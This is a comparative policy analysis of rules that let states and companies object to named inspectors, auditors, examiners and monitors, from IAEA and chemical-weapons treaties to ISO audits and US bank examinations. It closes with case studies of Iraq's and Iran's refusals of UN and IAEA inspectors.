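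The convention makes a state object to an inspector before it knows which site the team will visit and who is coming, and this is probably the convention's most useful protection for the inspectorate. A state that is hiding something would gain most from a refusal once it had that information, because it could then work out which member of the team was likely to spot the problem. The disadvantage is that a state that discovers a real security problem at the last moment can't remove the suspected spy from the team, so it has to rely on escorts and on limits to what the team sees. In challenge inspections, which one member state requests because it suspects another of a violation, those limits may include letting only individual inspectors into certain parts of the site, as in the American arrangement with the IAEA.

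The convention also covers states that refuse too many people. Each state must accept enough inspectors for the Technical Secretariat to have people available and to rotate them. If the director-general believes that refusals prevent this or otherwise hamper the inspectorate's work, he or she must refer the issue to the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states. The Inspectors Document of 1961 allows the head of the IAEA to make such a referral but does not require it. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because the duty under the chemical weapons convention applies only if the director-general believes there is a problem.

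In challenge inspections, nationals of the accusing and accused states also can't serve on the team, which removes the most obvious ground for suspicion without singling out anyone. The accusing state may propose an observer. The inspected state may refuse that person, though as a rule it should accept. If it refuses, the inspectors must record the refusal in their final report, which makes sure that other governments find out. The observer isn't an inspector, so a refusal may do little harm to the inspection.

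### Visits to prisons and landmine missions

The Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture, adopted in 2002, set up a Subcommittee on Prevention that visits prisons, police cells and other places of detention. Under Article 13, at least two of its members make each visit. They may bring outside experts from a roster of people proposed by states and UN bodies. The host state "may oppose the inclusion of a specific expert in the visit", and the Subcommittee must then propose another. The article sets no deadline for objecting and does not require the state to give reasons.

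Article 13 doesn't let the host veto the Subcommittee's own members. The states that have joined the protocol elect them, so a single government can vote against a candidate but can't exclude an elected member from a visit. The veto over experts might still matter. If the members on a visit are lawyers and the expert is a forensic doctor, the doctor may be the only one able to tell whether a prisoner's injuries fit the guards' account. The protocol has no special remedy for repeated objections to experts. If a state refuses to cooperate with the Subcommittee more generally, for example by denying access, the UN Committee against Torture may make a public statement.

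The Mine Ban Convention of 1997 has no permanent inspectorate. Under Article 8, a meeting of its member states can vote to send a fact-finding mission of up to nine experts to a state whose compliance is in doubt. The UN Secretary-General keeps a list of qualified experts named by member states. Everyone on the list counts as designated for all missions unless a state rejects that person in writing.

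The landmine treaty sets no fixed number of days for objecting to an expert, but a state's declaration has an effect only if the state makes it before the Secretary-General appoints that expert to the mission. As with chemical weapons, a state can't wait for the final team and then strike a member. The landmine rule is a little looser, though, because the Secretary-General has to consult the state under suspicion before appointing the mission. If possible names come up in those talks, the state may still have time to reject one. Nationals of the states that asked for the mission, or that it directly affects, can't take part.

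### Which side each rule protects

Several of these provisions protect the host. It can refuse an inspector without revealing what it knows or suspects, and the IAEA and chemical weapons rules let it later reject an inspector it had accepted who behaves badly. Excluding certain nationals protects it from an adversary's citizens even if it overlooks a name on a long list. Secrecy rules give it some protection against the inspectors it accepts. For older safeguards agreements, these rules are in the IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968).

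Acceptance by silence, deadlines, the ban on late objections and the requirement to accept enough people all protect the inspectorate. The duty to replace a rejected inspector helps both sides, because the host gets somebody else and the inspection can go ahead. But the inspectorate also has to propose someone else when it might prefer to defend its first choice. None of these treaties lets the inspectorate or its governing body overrule an individual refusal on the grounds that the state's reasons were bad.

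The remedies for abuse mostly apply when refusals stop inspections or leave too few inspectors. In the earlier example, a state that refused the three strictest of ten inspectors cut the chance of detection from 55% to 40%, though the remaining seven might well be enough for rotation. The chemical weapons rule could cover such a case, because refusals that "otherwise" hamper the inspectorate's work are also grounds for referral. The IAEA's test of whether refusals "would impede the inspections" might cover it too, if read generously. Under either rule, the head of the inspectorate would have to argue that some inspectors are much better than others, which is awkward because the organisation has certified them all as qualified.

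Secrecy can also protect a state that abuses its veto. The confidentiality rule in the IAEA's 1972 model plausibly covers a letter rejecting an inspector. The Board can see the letter and react to a suspicious refusal, but other governments and the public may hear of it only if the dispute grows, as it did with Iran. Only the chemical weapons treaty's rule on observers requires inspectors to record a refusal in their report.

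| Rules | If the state doesn't answer | Time limit | Reasons | Objection after notice of a visit | Replacement | Remedy for abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Inspectors Document (1961) and INFCIRC/153 (1972) | No designation | 30 days to answer; later objection at any time | Not required | Possible | Agency must propose someone else | Director general can refer repeated refusals to the Board |
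| IAEA Additional Protocol, Article 11 (1997) | Inspector counts as designated | 3 months; later withdrawal at any time | Not required | Possible | As in the underlying agreement | As in the underlying agreement |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Verification Annex, Part II | Inspector counts as designated | 30 days from acknowledgement; later objections take effect after 30 days | Optional | Not allowed for that inspection | Further names as necessary | Director-general must refer refusals that hamper the work to the Executive Council |
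| Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture, Article 13 (outside experts only) | Expert can take part | None | Not required | No ban | Subcommittee must propose someone else | None specific to refusals |
| Mine Ban Convention, Article 8 | Expert counts as designated | Before appointment to the mission | Not required | No effect once the expert has been appointed | No explicit duty | None specific to refusals |

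## Rules that let companies object to named auditors and examiners

Under the inspection treaties, a state can refuse an inspector without giving a reason, and the inspectorate can't overrule the refusal. Companies usually have weaker rights. A company that objects to a named auditor normally has to give a reason, and the body that sent the auditor decides whether to accept it. US banks have no say in who examines them. But companies hire their own financial auditors and can dismiss them.

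### Certification audits

A company that wants its quality management certified, for example, hires a certification body (a certifier), whose auditors check the company against a published standard. Certifiers must also follow a standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. Its clause 9.2.3.5, on objections, appears in the *Assessment Checklist for ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 + ISO/IEC 17021-3:2017* (2021), which the Philippine Accreditation Bureau (PAB) uses to check certifiers. The certifier must give the client the name of each audit team member and, on request, some background information, early enough for the client to object to any auditor or technical expert and for the certifier to "reconstitute the team in response to any valid objection".

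The clause doesn't define a valid objection, set a deadline in days or limit the number of objections. It also doesn't specify who decides whether an objection is valid, but presumably the certifier does, since it is the one that changes the team. Under other clauses, certifiers may use only people who can show that they have no conflict of interest, and a consultant who has advised the client on its management system must wait two years before auditing it. An objection based on either rule should succeed. Clients should not be able to reject an auditor for being too thorough last time, though few would openly give that reason.

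Clients have more power over people who accompany the auditors. The certifier and the client must agree in advance to any observers, so a client can keep an observer out by not agreeing. They must also agree on the role of technical experts, who advise the auditors but can't audit. A client that failed to remove an expert could still try to narrow the expert's role.

The certifier also has a commercial reason to give way, because replacing one auditor costs little and a client that doesn't get its way can move to another certifier. The standard forbids the certifier to let commercial pressure compromise its impartiality. In its notice *Rights and Responsibilities*, ANAB, an American body that oversees certifiers, asks clients to report when they change certifier because they are dissatisfied, but a client that left because its auditor was too strict has little reason to say so.

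AI developers have the same right to object if they seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI systems. Their certifiers must also follow ISO/IEC 42006, which makes some objections harder to sustain. According to the *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS* (2026) from NABCB, India's accreditor, a certifier has no conflict of interest merely because it gives generic lectures on AI management in courses open to the public. Preliminary work doesn't create a conflict either if its only purpose is to determine the audit's scope and whether the client is ready. These audits examine how a company manages its AI systems and don't replace tests of what a model can do.

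### How accreditors handle objections

Accreditation bodies (accreditors) in turn assess the certifiers. ISO/IEC 17011 (ISO, 2017), the standard for accreditors, requires them to disclose the names and employers of the assessment team and any observers in advance. The certifier can object to any of them "with supporting justification", and the accreditor must have a policy for dealing with objections. The standard lets the accreditor decide what that policy contains.

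The certifier has a stronger right if the accreditor wants to outsource part of the assessment to another organisation, because this requires the certifier's consent. But an outside specialist who works under an individual contract and the accreditor's own management system doesn't count as outsourced, so the accreditor can use one without giving the certifier a veto.

Accreditors in Britain and France have set different detailed rules for objections. The 2021 edition of *General Principles for the Assessment of Conformity Assessment Bodies*, from Britain's national accreditor, UKAS, gave certifiers, laboratories and other accredited bodies ten working days to object after learning who was on the team. The objection had to be "reasonable and justifiable". UKAS would then try to find an alternative, but it could still appoint the original assessor if no suitable alternative existed or if it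 found the grounds unreasonable. UKAS issued a new edition in March 2025.

The 2021 edition also allowed unannounced assessments, in some cases with at most a day's warning and no assessment plan in advance. It did not explain how the ten-day period for objections applied to these visits. If UKAS had to wait ten working days, the visit would not really be unannounced, so the right to object probably matters mostly for planned assessments.

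The French accreditor's procedure, Cofrac's *Récusation*, is much more specific. An objection goes through the following steps:

1. Cofrac sends the names, employers and tasks of the proposed team, with a list of work they have declared for organisations that Cofrac might assess.
2. The body has eight days to object in writing, with reasons and evidence.
3. The Cofrac employee in charge of the file rules on the objection, within eight days if possible.
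4. If the employee accepts the objection, Cofrac proposes a new team. If not, the employee explains why in writing.
5. The body then has another eight days to contest the decision before the chair of the relevant committee and two members whom the chair selects.

Cofrac accepts only narrow grounds for objecting to an assessor's links with a competitor. An objection can succeed if the assessor personally works in the activity under assessment and the assessor's employer currently competes with the assessed body for that activity in the same region. It fails if the employer competes only in work the assessor doesn't do, if the competitor is another company in the employer's group, or if the only link is past bids for the same contracts. AI developers also worry that evaluators might carry secrets to rivals, and Cofrac's distinctions would help to separate evaluators with a direct link to a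 competing product from those with a distant commercial connection.

Cofrac also sensibly limits complaints of bad behaviour. In principle, it won't accept one if the assessor has never assessed the body before, or if the body didn't report the problem on the feedback form after the earlier assessment. It may also reject complaints about personal friction from more than three years ago. This makes it harder for a body to wait until an assessor is due to return before alleging that they were rude.

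An objection that the assessor lacks the right technical competence is easier to make. Cofrac will replace the person unless it thinks the body has made an obvious error of judgement. A body that wanted to remove a strict assessor might do best to call them a poor match for the technical scope, especially since few people outside the field could tell whether this was true.

Cofrac sets no general limit on the number of objections, but if handling unjustified ones delays the assessment beyond the maximum permitted interval, the body being assessed risks a lapse or suspension of its accreditation. Under the treaties, by contrast, a state can usually gain time by refusing inspectors. When Cofrac rejects an objection, it also tells the assessors concerned and the head of the team so that they can take the necessary precautions, which might make the visit tense.

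UKAS allows a true veto only in its appeals procedure. According to UKAS, a body that appeals against a decision can object once to members of the review panel. The chairman of UKAS then chooses replacements, whom the appellant can't reject. Allowing one objection gives the appellant some protection against a biased panel without letting it reject one panel after another. The appellant might still distrust the replacements, since the head of the organisation it is appealing against chooses them.

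### Bank and insurance examiners

US bank examiners are public officials, and the statutes they work under give banks no right to refuse them. The National Bank Act requires the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, to appoint examiners and send them as often as he or she considers necessary. The Federal Deposit Insurance Act gives the board of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation a similar power to appoint examiners.

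A bank can tell the agency that an examiner has a conflict of interest. Federal criminal law bars examiners from taking part in matters that affect their own financial interests and from borrowing from banks they examine, with exceptions for some credit cards and home mortgages. A senior examiner of a bank generally can't take a job there for a year after leaving the agency. If the bank reports a conflict, the agency decides whether the examiner should step aside, normally on the advice of its ethics officials, and the bank can't insist on a replacement.

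This leaves a bank exposed if an examiner is hostile or careless, but the law offers other protection. Since 1994, each federal banking agency has had to provide an ombudsman, safeguards against retaliation by examiners, and an internal appeals process for important supervisory findings, such as ratings and loan classifications. A bank can contest an examiner's conclusions, but the statute doesn't list the choice of examiner among the findings open to appeal.

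Insurance works much the same way, although each state has its own law. Most states follow the National Association of Insurance Commissioners' Model Law on Examinations. Under the model, the state's insurance commissioner issues a warrant that names the examiners. The commissioner may not appoint anyone who has a conflict of interest or a financial stake in the insurer, apart from some ordinary ties such as holding one of its policies. The model gives the insurer no power to reject an examiner, and an insurer that refuses to submit to the examination can lose its licence. The insurer can, however, respond in writing to the draft report before the commissioner adopts it.

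The model allows commissioners to hire independent actuaries and accountants who sometimes work for insurers. A strict conflict rule without that exception could leave a state short of specialists. The commissioner, who wants the examination to succeed, judges whether a specialist is too close to the industry.

### Corporate monitors

In some American criminal cases, a company avoids trial or conviction by agreeing to reform. The agreement may require it to pay for a monitor, an outsider who checks whether it keeps its promises. The company proposes candidates, and the Justice Department may reject them, which reverses the roles in the IAEA's procedure.

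The Justice Department had a good reason to give companies a part in the selection. In 2007 a federal prosecutor in New Jersey chose John Ashcroft, the attorney general under whom he had served, to monitor the medical device maker Zimmer, which expected to pay between $28 million and $52 million. Critics saw the appointment as a valuable favour to a former boss, and companies had reason to fear that prosecutors would appoint friends who charged high fees. The following year the department issued new rules, the Morford Memorandum. Each part of the department had to have a committee of prosecutors to consider "the selection or veto, as appropriate, of monitor candidates", according to Morgan Lewis' *US Department of Justice Releases New Corporate Monitor Policy* (2025).

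The US Department of Justice's *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*, issued in May 2025, replaced the division's memorandums of 2009, 2018 and 2023. It kept much of the earlier selection process, according to the law firm Benesch. The company recommends a pool of candidates, a standing committee takes part in the selection, and the assistant attorney general and the deputy attorney general's office must approve the final choice. The policy also provides for meetings between the company, the monitor and the government, partly to prevent overreach by the monitor. The company can use these meetings to complain about the monitor, but they do not give it the power to dismiss one.

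Other parts of the US Department of Justice have had their own monitor selection policies. The *Consumer Protection Branch Monitor Selection Policy* (2023) required the company to state its first, second and third choices. Candidates who represented other clients in cases involving the department had to tell those clients about their candidacy, and either obtain a waiver or withdraw from the case. Otherwise, another client's case might lead a monitor to go easy on the company or try to please the prosecutors.

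Nominating candidates gives a company a lot of influence, because it can put forward only lenient ones, as in the earlier shortlist example. The department can reject everyone on the list, provided that prosecutors recognise lenient candidates and are willing to wait. Candidates who hope for future monitorships need a good reputation with the department as well as with companies, so they have less incentive to be lenient than an auditor who has to please only the client.

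The US Department of Justice's Antitrust Division requires a written record of the selected candidate's qualifications, the reasons for and against selecting that person, and the other candidates the company proposed. This record would help to expose a poor choice. The prosecutors involved must certify that they have followed conflict-of-interest rules, so the record guards against favouritism on both sides. It probably does little to deter companies if only the department sees it.

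### Skilled persons in British finance

British financial regulators can require an independent report on a firm under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. The reviewer, known in the law as a "skilled person", is usually an accounting firm, law firm or consultancy. The two main regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, can each use one of two methods.

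Under the first, the firm appoints a reviewer whom the regulator has nominated or approved. The firm can suggest someone it trusts with its secrets or someone who already understands its business, but the regulator can refuse. Under the second, which became available in 2013, the regulator appoints the reviewer and notifies the firm. The firm normally pays in either case.

The second method strengthens the regulator's position under the first. If a firm proposes one lenient reviewer after another, the regulator can stop negotiating and appoint its own. Under its usual process, the Justice Department chooses from candidates the company proposes, so it has no equally simple remedy if the company keeps submitting bad lists.

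Regulators also impose terms on reviewers whom firms appoint. The contract must require and permit the reviewer to cooperate with the regulator and to report certain serious concerns to it directly, so the firm can't use confidentiality to prevent this. But the law refers only to a "person", which can be an organisation. A regulator that approves a large accounting firm may not have examined every member of its team unless it asked for their names.

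### Financial auditors

Companies have the most control over financial auditors. In the United States, the audit committee of a listed company's board, made up of independent directors, hires the auditor, sets its pay and can dismiss it. The committee's independence from management gives a strict auditor some protection from executives who want to remove it, but the committee is still part of the company being audited.

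The main safeguard is disclosure. When a company that reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) dismisses its auditor, it must file a public notice, Form 8-K, within four business days. If it dismisses the auditor on a Monday, investors should know by Friday, barring a holiday. The notice has to say:

- whether the auditor resigned, declined to stand again or was dismissed;
- whether the audit committee recommended or approved the change;
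- whether either of the auditor's last two annual reports contained an adverse or qualified opinion, or a refusal to give one;
- whether the two sides had serious disagreements about accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit in that period or since, including any they later resolved;
- whether the auditor had warned of certain other problems, such as unreliable statements from management.

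The company must also ask the former auditor for a letter saying whether the auditor agrees with this account, and must file the letter within ten business days of the notice. This is an unusually strong protection because the former auditor can publicly contradict the company. The company must also disclose certain earlier consultations with the new auditor, such as those about how to account for a particular transaction, which makes it harder to shop for an auditor who has promised a convenient answer.

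However, the company doesn't have to give its reason for the dismissal. An audit firm may also hesitate to call an argument a serious disagreement when other potential clients can read what it says. Experiments and statistical studies on how clients' power to choose auditors affects the auditors' work are covered later.

A company must file a Form 8-K when it changes audit firms, but not when the firm changes the lead partner on the audit. If the partner objects to how the company reports revenue and the company persuades the firm to send someone else, no Form 8-K is required. A separate filing names the lead partner each year, so an attentive investor could spot the change. But partners must leave that role after five years anyway, and the filing doesn't include the reason when one leaves early.

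The SEC forbids executives from putting improper pressure on auditors. When it adopted the rule in 2003, it gave the example of trying to remove a partner who objects to the company's accounting. Improper pressure is hard to prove because a company can say it wanted someone with more experience in its industry.

### Which companies have the most control

The table ranks the schemes from most to least control over the individual overseer.

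| Scheme | The company's power | Who has the final say | Protection against a pretext |
|---|---|---|---|
| US financial audit | Hires and dismisses the audit firm; may press for another partner | The company's audit committee | Public notice and the former auditor's letter; ban on improper pressure |
| ISO certification audit | Chooses the certifier; can object to auditors | The certifier, for objections | The objection must be valid; an accreditor checks the certifier |
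| US corporate monitor | Proposes candidates | Justice Department | Department can reject candidates; conflict checks |
| Section 166, firm appoints | Proposes a reviewer | Regulator | Regulator can refuse or appoint its own |
| Assessment by an accreditor | Can object with reasons | Accreditor | Accreditor can keep its choice; Cofrac lists bad grounds and penalises delay |
| US bank or insurance examination; section 166, regulator appoints | Can report a conflict of interest | Regulator | No right of objection to misuse |

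Certification audits rank above monitors because the client can change certifier. On paper, the client can only object, much like a body under assessment by UKAS. But a certifier that rejects a bad objection risks losing the client to a competitor, while UKAS faces little such risk at home because it is Britain's sole national accreditor.

The bottom row could understate the influence of large banks. A bank might complain about an examiner to the agency's managers, who could reassign the examiner without recording an objection. The bank has no right to a reassignment, but supervisory records are mostly confidential, so outsiders would have trouble learning how often this happens or whether the reassigned examiners are the strict ones.

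## How Iraq and Iran used objections to inspectors

Most objections to individual inspectors stay confidential, but Iraq in 1997–98 and Iran since 2007 made theirs in public, so outsiders have some chance of working out what a government wants when it refuses an inspector. Iran used a right in its safeguards agreement, while Iraq refused inspectors without having any right to do so.

### Iraq expels the Americans

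After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to oversee the destruction of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. An economic embargo would remain in place until the Council accepted that the weapons were gone. The Council's resolutions required Iraq to cooperate without conditions and gave it no say over who the inspectors were.

On 23 October 1997 the Council threatened a travel ban on Iraqi officials who obstructed UNSCOM. Five members, including Russia, China and France, abstained. Six days later Iraq's UN ambassador forwarded an ultimatum from the deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, in *Letter dated 29 October 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (Hamdoon, 1997). From 1 a.m. the next day, Iraq would work with UNSCOM only if no American took part in its activities in the country. The Americans already there had a week to leave.

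Aziz's main complaint was that the United States meant to keep the embargo whatever Iraq did, and that Americans in senior UNSCOM posts were helping by dragging out the work. He wrote that just one such inspector could "fabricate a crisis" that Washington would use to push new resolutions through the Council. He also called UNSCOM's American U-2 surveillance aircraft a spy plane. He offered to admit verifiers from any other country on the Council if the Americans left.

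Richard Butler, who headed UNSCOM, suspended its operations the same day. He told a United Nations (1997) press briefing that no country had the right to dictate the nationality of his staff. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, said that six of the roughly 40 inspectors in Iraq were American, so UNSCOM could have carried on with most of its people. Butler instead resumed work on 3 November with Americans on the teams, and Iraq turned inspectors away from sites because of their nationality that day and on the next four. Iraq also moved equipment with both civilian and military uses that UNSCOM was monitoring, and said it wanted to protect the equipment from an American attack.

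The Council responded on 12 November by unanimously adopting Resolution 1137 (United Nations, 1997), which imposed the travel ban on the officials responsible until one day after Butler reported unrestricted access. Egypt, which had abstained in October, said Iraq had left it no other option. Iraq expelled the Americans the next day but told the UN that other staff were welcome to stay, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Condemns Iraq's Expulsion of Special Commission Members* (1997). Butler withdrew almost everyone. A week later Iraq agreed with Russia to take back the full staff, including the Americans, and inspections resumed on 22 November (UNSCOM, *Chronology of Main Events*).

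Iraq had wanted inspections to go on without Americans. Butler's response prevented that, but few if any inspections took place for more than three weeks. UNSCOM later found no evidence that Iraq had misused the monitored equipment while the teams were away, but things could easily have gone worse. The result also depended on the Council, whose members had disagreed in October about how hard to press Iraq but could all oppose the ban on a single nationality.

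### The blocking of Scott Ritter's team

Iraq tried a narrower objection two months later. On 11 January 1998 an inspection team arrived under Scott Ritter, an American former Marine who led UNSCOM's investigations into how Iraq hid its weapons. The next day it inspected seven sites, including the headquarters of the General Security directorate, an intelligence service site, and Abu Ghraib prison. That evening Iraq announced that the team could do no more work until the permanent members of the Security Council had an equal share in the team. The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq to Block U.S.-Led Arms Inspections* reported that Iraq's news agency also called Ritter a spy and said that other inspectors could continue.

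The two sides disagreed even about who was on the team. Iraq counted nine Americans, five Britons, a Russian and an Australian. Butler included staff who lived in Baghdad and counted 44 people from 17 nations, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 12 January 1998 from the Executive Chairman* (1998). Iraq replied that most of those people drove cars, ran equipment or watched the exits. Only four of them, one an interpreter, had entered the three most sensitive sites. Iraq seems to have had the better argument on this narrow point, since the people who asked the questions and wrote the reports were mostly American and British.

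Iraq's claim that the sites had nothing to do with its decision is less convincing. In the United Nations' *Letter dated 13 January 1998 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (1998), Iraq pointed out that the team had finished its work at all seven sites, and that six to nine inspectors, instead of the usual four, had entered the sensitive ones. But the inspections were due to last until 16 January, and Ritter had told his escorts what he was looking for, including evidence that Iraq had tested chemical and biological agents on prisoners. If Iraq had something to hide, it would have learned a lot from that first day. Iraq also spent several paragraphs of the letter attacking Ritter's reasons for the inspections, which suggests that it cared about more than the inspectors' nationalities.

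At a five-minute meeting on 14 January, the Council deplored Iraq's action and called it a clear violation (United Nations, 1998). Iraq kept blocking the team. When Butler visited Baghdad the following week, he said that Iraq could not dictate who was on an inspection team. Aziz didn't dispute this, but described the national and ethnic mix he would prefer. In his report on the talks, the United Nations' *Letter dated 22 January 1998 from the Executive Chairman* (1998), Butler also complained that Iraqi escorts had been questioning chief inspectors about their colleagues' nationality and expertise, as though Iraq could object to individuals. Aziz called the questions natural curiosity after seven years of inspections. He added that if Iraq wanted to block an inspection, it did so as a political decision and accepted the consequences.

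In February Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, signed a memorandum in which Iraq again promised unrestricted access. UNSCOM agreed to respect Iraq's legitimate concerns about security, sovereignty and dignity. A special group with its own procedures would visit eight presidential sites that Iraq had declared off limits. Iraq had gained some influence over how those sites were inspected, mainly by keeping all inspectors out. Its objection to Ritter's team had achieved little and had led to another condemnation.

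### How much of the espionage charge was true

Iraq's charge of espionage turned out to be partly true. In January 1999, Gellman (1999) reported in the *Washington Post* that Annan had evidence he found convincing that inspectors had helped American eavesdropping. Butler denied that his staff were spies or had helped anyone spy, according to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999). In *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999), American officials said they had received intelligence, but only as a by-product of the search for weapons.

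Within two days, Lippman and Gellman (1999) gave more detail in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*. They reported that for nearly three years the United States had intermittently listened to the coded radio traffic of Saddam Hussein's innermost security forces through equipment that inspectors had secretly installed. In 1996 and 1997 inspectors carried commercial receivers, and the recordings were delivered by hand to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States.

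UNSCOM knew about that work. In March, Gellman (1999) reported that American intelligence services had also placed agents and equipment in UN teams to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, apparently without UNSCOM's knowledge. A White House spokesman replied that everything the United States did was meant to help UNSCOM find hidden weapons, according to CBS News.

So Aziz was right that some of the inspectors' work served American intelligence. The January reports suggested that information from UNSCOM had helped Washington choose targets for air strikes on Iraq in December 1998, according to Arms Control Today. But Iraq had long deceived inspectors. It denied until 1995 that it had an offensive biological weapons programme, and it declared 260 litres of the nerve agent VX when it had made at least 3.9 tonnes, about 15 times as much.

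The two motives in Ritter's case are hard to separate because they applied to the same work. Ritter investigated the security services because UNSCOM suspected them of hiding weapons, but those services also protected Saddam Hussein. An inspector who learned how they moved weapons could also learn how they moved him, and so could threaten the regime while doing what the Council had asked.

Banning Americans was still a crude remedy. It might have disrupted the secret American operation, but it would not have stopped a British inspector with a receiver, and it would have excluded Americans who were not spies. In 1999 a UN panel proposed a better remedy, which addressed divided loyalty without letting the overseen party choose its inspectors. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the inspectorate would employ its own inspectors wherever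 possible instead of borrowing them from governments, and would use monitoring only to carry out Council resolutions.

### Iran bars 38 inspectors in 2007

Iran's first large refusal followed UN sanctions. In December 2006 the Security Council restricted trade with Iran because it would not stop enriching uranium, and days later Iran's parliament told the government to revise its cooperation with the IAEA, as Fox News reported. On 22 January 2007 a senior member of parliament, Alaeddin Boroujerdi, announced that Iran had barred 38 inspectors. Boroujerdi called this the first step under the new law, according to McDonough's *Iran Bars 38 IAEA Inspectors*.

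Iranian officials did not agree on a reason for barring the 38 IAEA inspectors. Ynetnews' *Iran bars 38 UN atomic inspectors* quotes Boroujerdi as saying that nationality was "not the main basis", although Arms Control Wonk's *Two Can Play at This Game* (2007) describes all 38 as French, British, German or Canadian. Iran Watch's *Iran Bars 38 IAEA Inspectors* (2007) quotes an unnamed diplomat who spoke of inspectors behaving unprofessionally. Iran Watch's *After Banning 38 IAEA Inspectors from Entering the Country* (2007) reports that a government spokesman called the decision routine and said that every government had a legitimate right to screen inspectors.

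The IAEA reacted mildly. *Statement by IAEA Spokesperson, Melissa Fleming on Iran* (Fleming, 2007) said that enough inspectors remained for the agency to do its job. The agency did not publish the rejected inspectors' specialities, so outsiders can't tell how much expertise it lost. It also wrote to Tehran asking it to reverse its decision, according to Dawn's *IAEA asks Iran to reverse decision* (2007). More than three and a half years later, the agency's next director general, Yukiya Amano, was still asking Iran to reconsider.

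### Two inspectors accused of false reporting in 2010

The 2010 refusal was much smaller and more personal. On 10 June the IAEA received a letter from Iran objecting to two inspectors who had recently worked there. Iran said their reporting on its nuclear programme was wrong, and its nuclear chief, Ali Akbar Salehi, accused them of filing false reports. The agency replied in *Inspectors in Iran* (IAEA, 2010) that it had full confidence in both inspectors and its report of 31 May was "fully accurate".

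An Iranian foreign ministry spokesman defended the decision by saying that Iran could reject inspectors because of their past conduct, and Salehi noted that it had accepted substitutes, according to VOA. Kyodo News' *IAEA chief calls on Iran to reconsider rejection of inspectors* (2010) reported that Iran's ambassador to the agency said every member state had this right and that Iran had accepted more than 150 other inspectors. Substitutes kept the number of inspectors up but had not seen what the two rejected inspectors had. In a report that September, the IAEA said Iran's objections were making its work harder. Iran does not appear to have taken either inspector back.

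### The enrichment experts in 2023

In September 2023 Iran removed several experienced inspectors at once, soon after removing another. All or most of them were specialists in enrichment, the process that can produce either reactor fuel or material for a bomb. In his statement that day, Grossi said that Iran had now removed about a third of the agency's core group of most experienced inspectors for the country. He accepted that the safeguards agreement "formally permitted" this, but condemned it as disproportionate and unprecedented. The agency lost these inspectors while Iran was enriching some uranium to 60%, not far below weapons grade.

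Iran removed the inspectors in the same week that the United States, Britain, France and Germany led a call at the IAEA's Board for Iran to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. A diplomat told reporters that Iran had removed every French and German member of the inspection team, and that the team had no American or British members left, according to Dawn (2023). But Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear agency, said the inspectors were removed because they had "politically oriented agendas", as Davenport reported.

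Unlike Butler, the IAEA did not withdraw all its inspectors. It had much less reason to, since Iran was using a right the agency had granted it, and a withdrawal would have left the enrichment plants unwatched. But this meant that Iran faced few consequences for its decision. The Board took no action that November, while Grossi was discussing the inspectors' return. In June 2024 the Board called on Iran to reverse its decision, but Eslami told Grossi that Iran's position would "remain as it is".

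During a visit by Grossi in November 2024, Iran agreed to consider four additional experienced inspectors, and he welcomed the decision in a statement to the Board (IAEA, 2024). The offer was for new names, so it would not necessarily have brought back anyone Iran had removed. In the same talks, Iran offered to stop increasing its stock of 60% enriched uranium if the Board did not pass a censure resolution, according to *Iran Offers to Cap Sensitive Uranium Stock as IAEA Resolution Looms* (Murphy, 2024).

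The Board passed its resolution on 21 November. The agency proposed the four inspectors by letter on 12 December, and Iran refused all of them four days later. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran blamed the events before the Board's meeting for compromising the two sides' joint efforts. That same month, though, Iran agreed to more frequent and more intensive inspections at Fordow, an underground enrichment plant where it had sharply increased production.

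### Was Iran removing the strictest inspectors?

The sequence of events gives some support to several explanations.

| Date | Whom Iran refused | What had just happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2007 | 38 inspectors, reportedly all French, British, German or Canadian | UN sanctions and a new Iranian law | Amano still seeking a reversal in September 2010 |
| June 2010 | Two inspectors who had recently worked in Iran | A report that Iran disputed, then UN sanctions on 9 June | Iran accepted substitutes |
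| September 2023 | Several experts, reportedly with every French and German inspector | Western-led call at the IAEA's Board | Iran refused to reverse |
| December 2024 | Four newly proposed inspectors | Resolution by the Board | No acceptance |

Every refusal came soon after pressure from the Security Council or the Board, as retaliation would. The timing is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because the Board meets about every three months and often discusses Iran, so a refusal at almost any time would have followed some criticism. But in 2007 and 2024 Iranian officials themselves linked the refusals to the pressure.

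Nationality explains much of which inspectors Iran removed. If the diplomat was right about 2023, Iran could have removed all the French and German inspectors without studying anyone's record. Both countries had just backed the call at the Board. They also have enrichment industries, which most countries lack, so removing their nationals would probably remove many enrichment experts even if Iran ignored expertise. The best test of whether Iran was targeting strict inspectors would be to compare the French and German inspectors it removed with those it kept, but it apparently kept none.

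Nationality can't fully explain whom Iran barred. About two thirds of the core group stayed in 2023, and they were experienced too, which counts against the idea that Iran was removing every expert it could. But *Iran Offers to Cap Sensitive Uranium Stock*, a Reuters report carried by Kayhan Life, said that Iran had barred most of the agency's enrichment experts. The third of the core group that Iran barred may therefore have included most of the people best able to judge an enrichment plant.

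The best evidence that Iran objected to inspectors for being strict comes from 2010, when it singled out two inspectors, complained about what they had written, and accepted others in their place. The IAEA stood by both the inspectors and the report. Iran's objection was fair if the report contained a serious mistake, as Iran claimed, but if the agency was right, Iran removed the inspectors for an accurate finding. The IAEA is not a neutral judge of its own staff, but it had more reason than Iran to want the report to be correct.

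Iran was also bargaining in late 2024, when it offered to consider accepting the four inspectors, then refused them after the Board's resolution. The offer had value only because the agency badly wanted experienced people. Iran had removed experts with little harm to itself and could then offer to consider others as a concession. Bargaining seems compatible with retaliation, since the inspectors whose removal hurts the agency most are also the most useful to bargain with.

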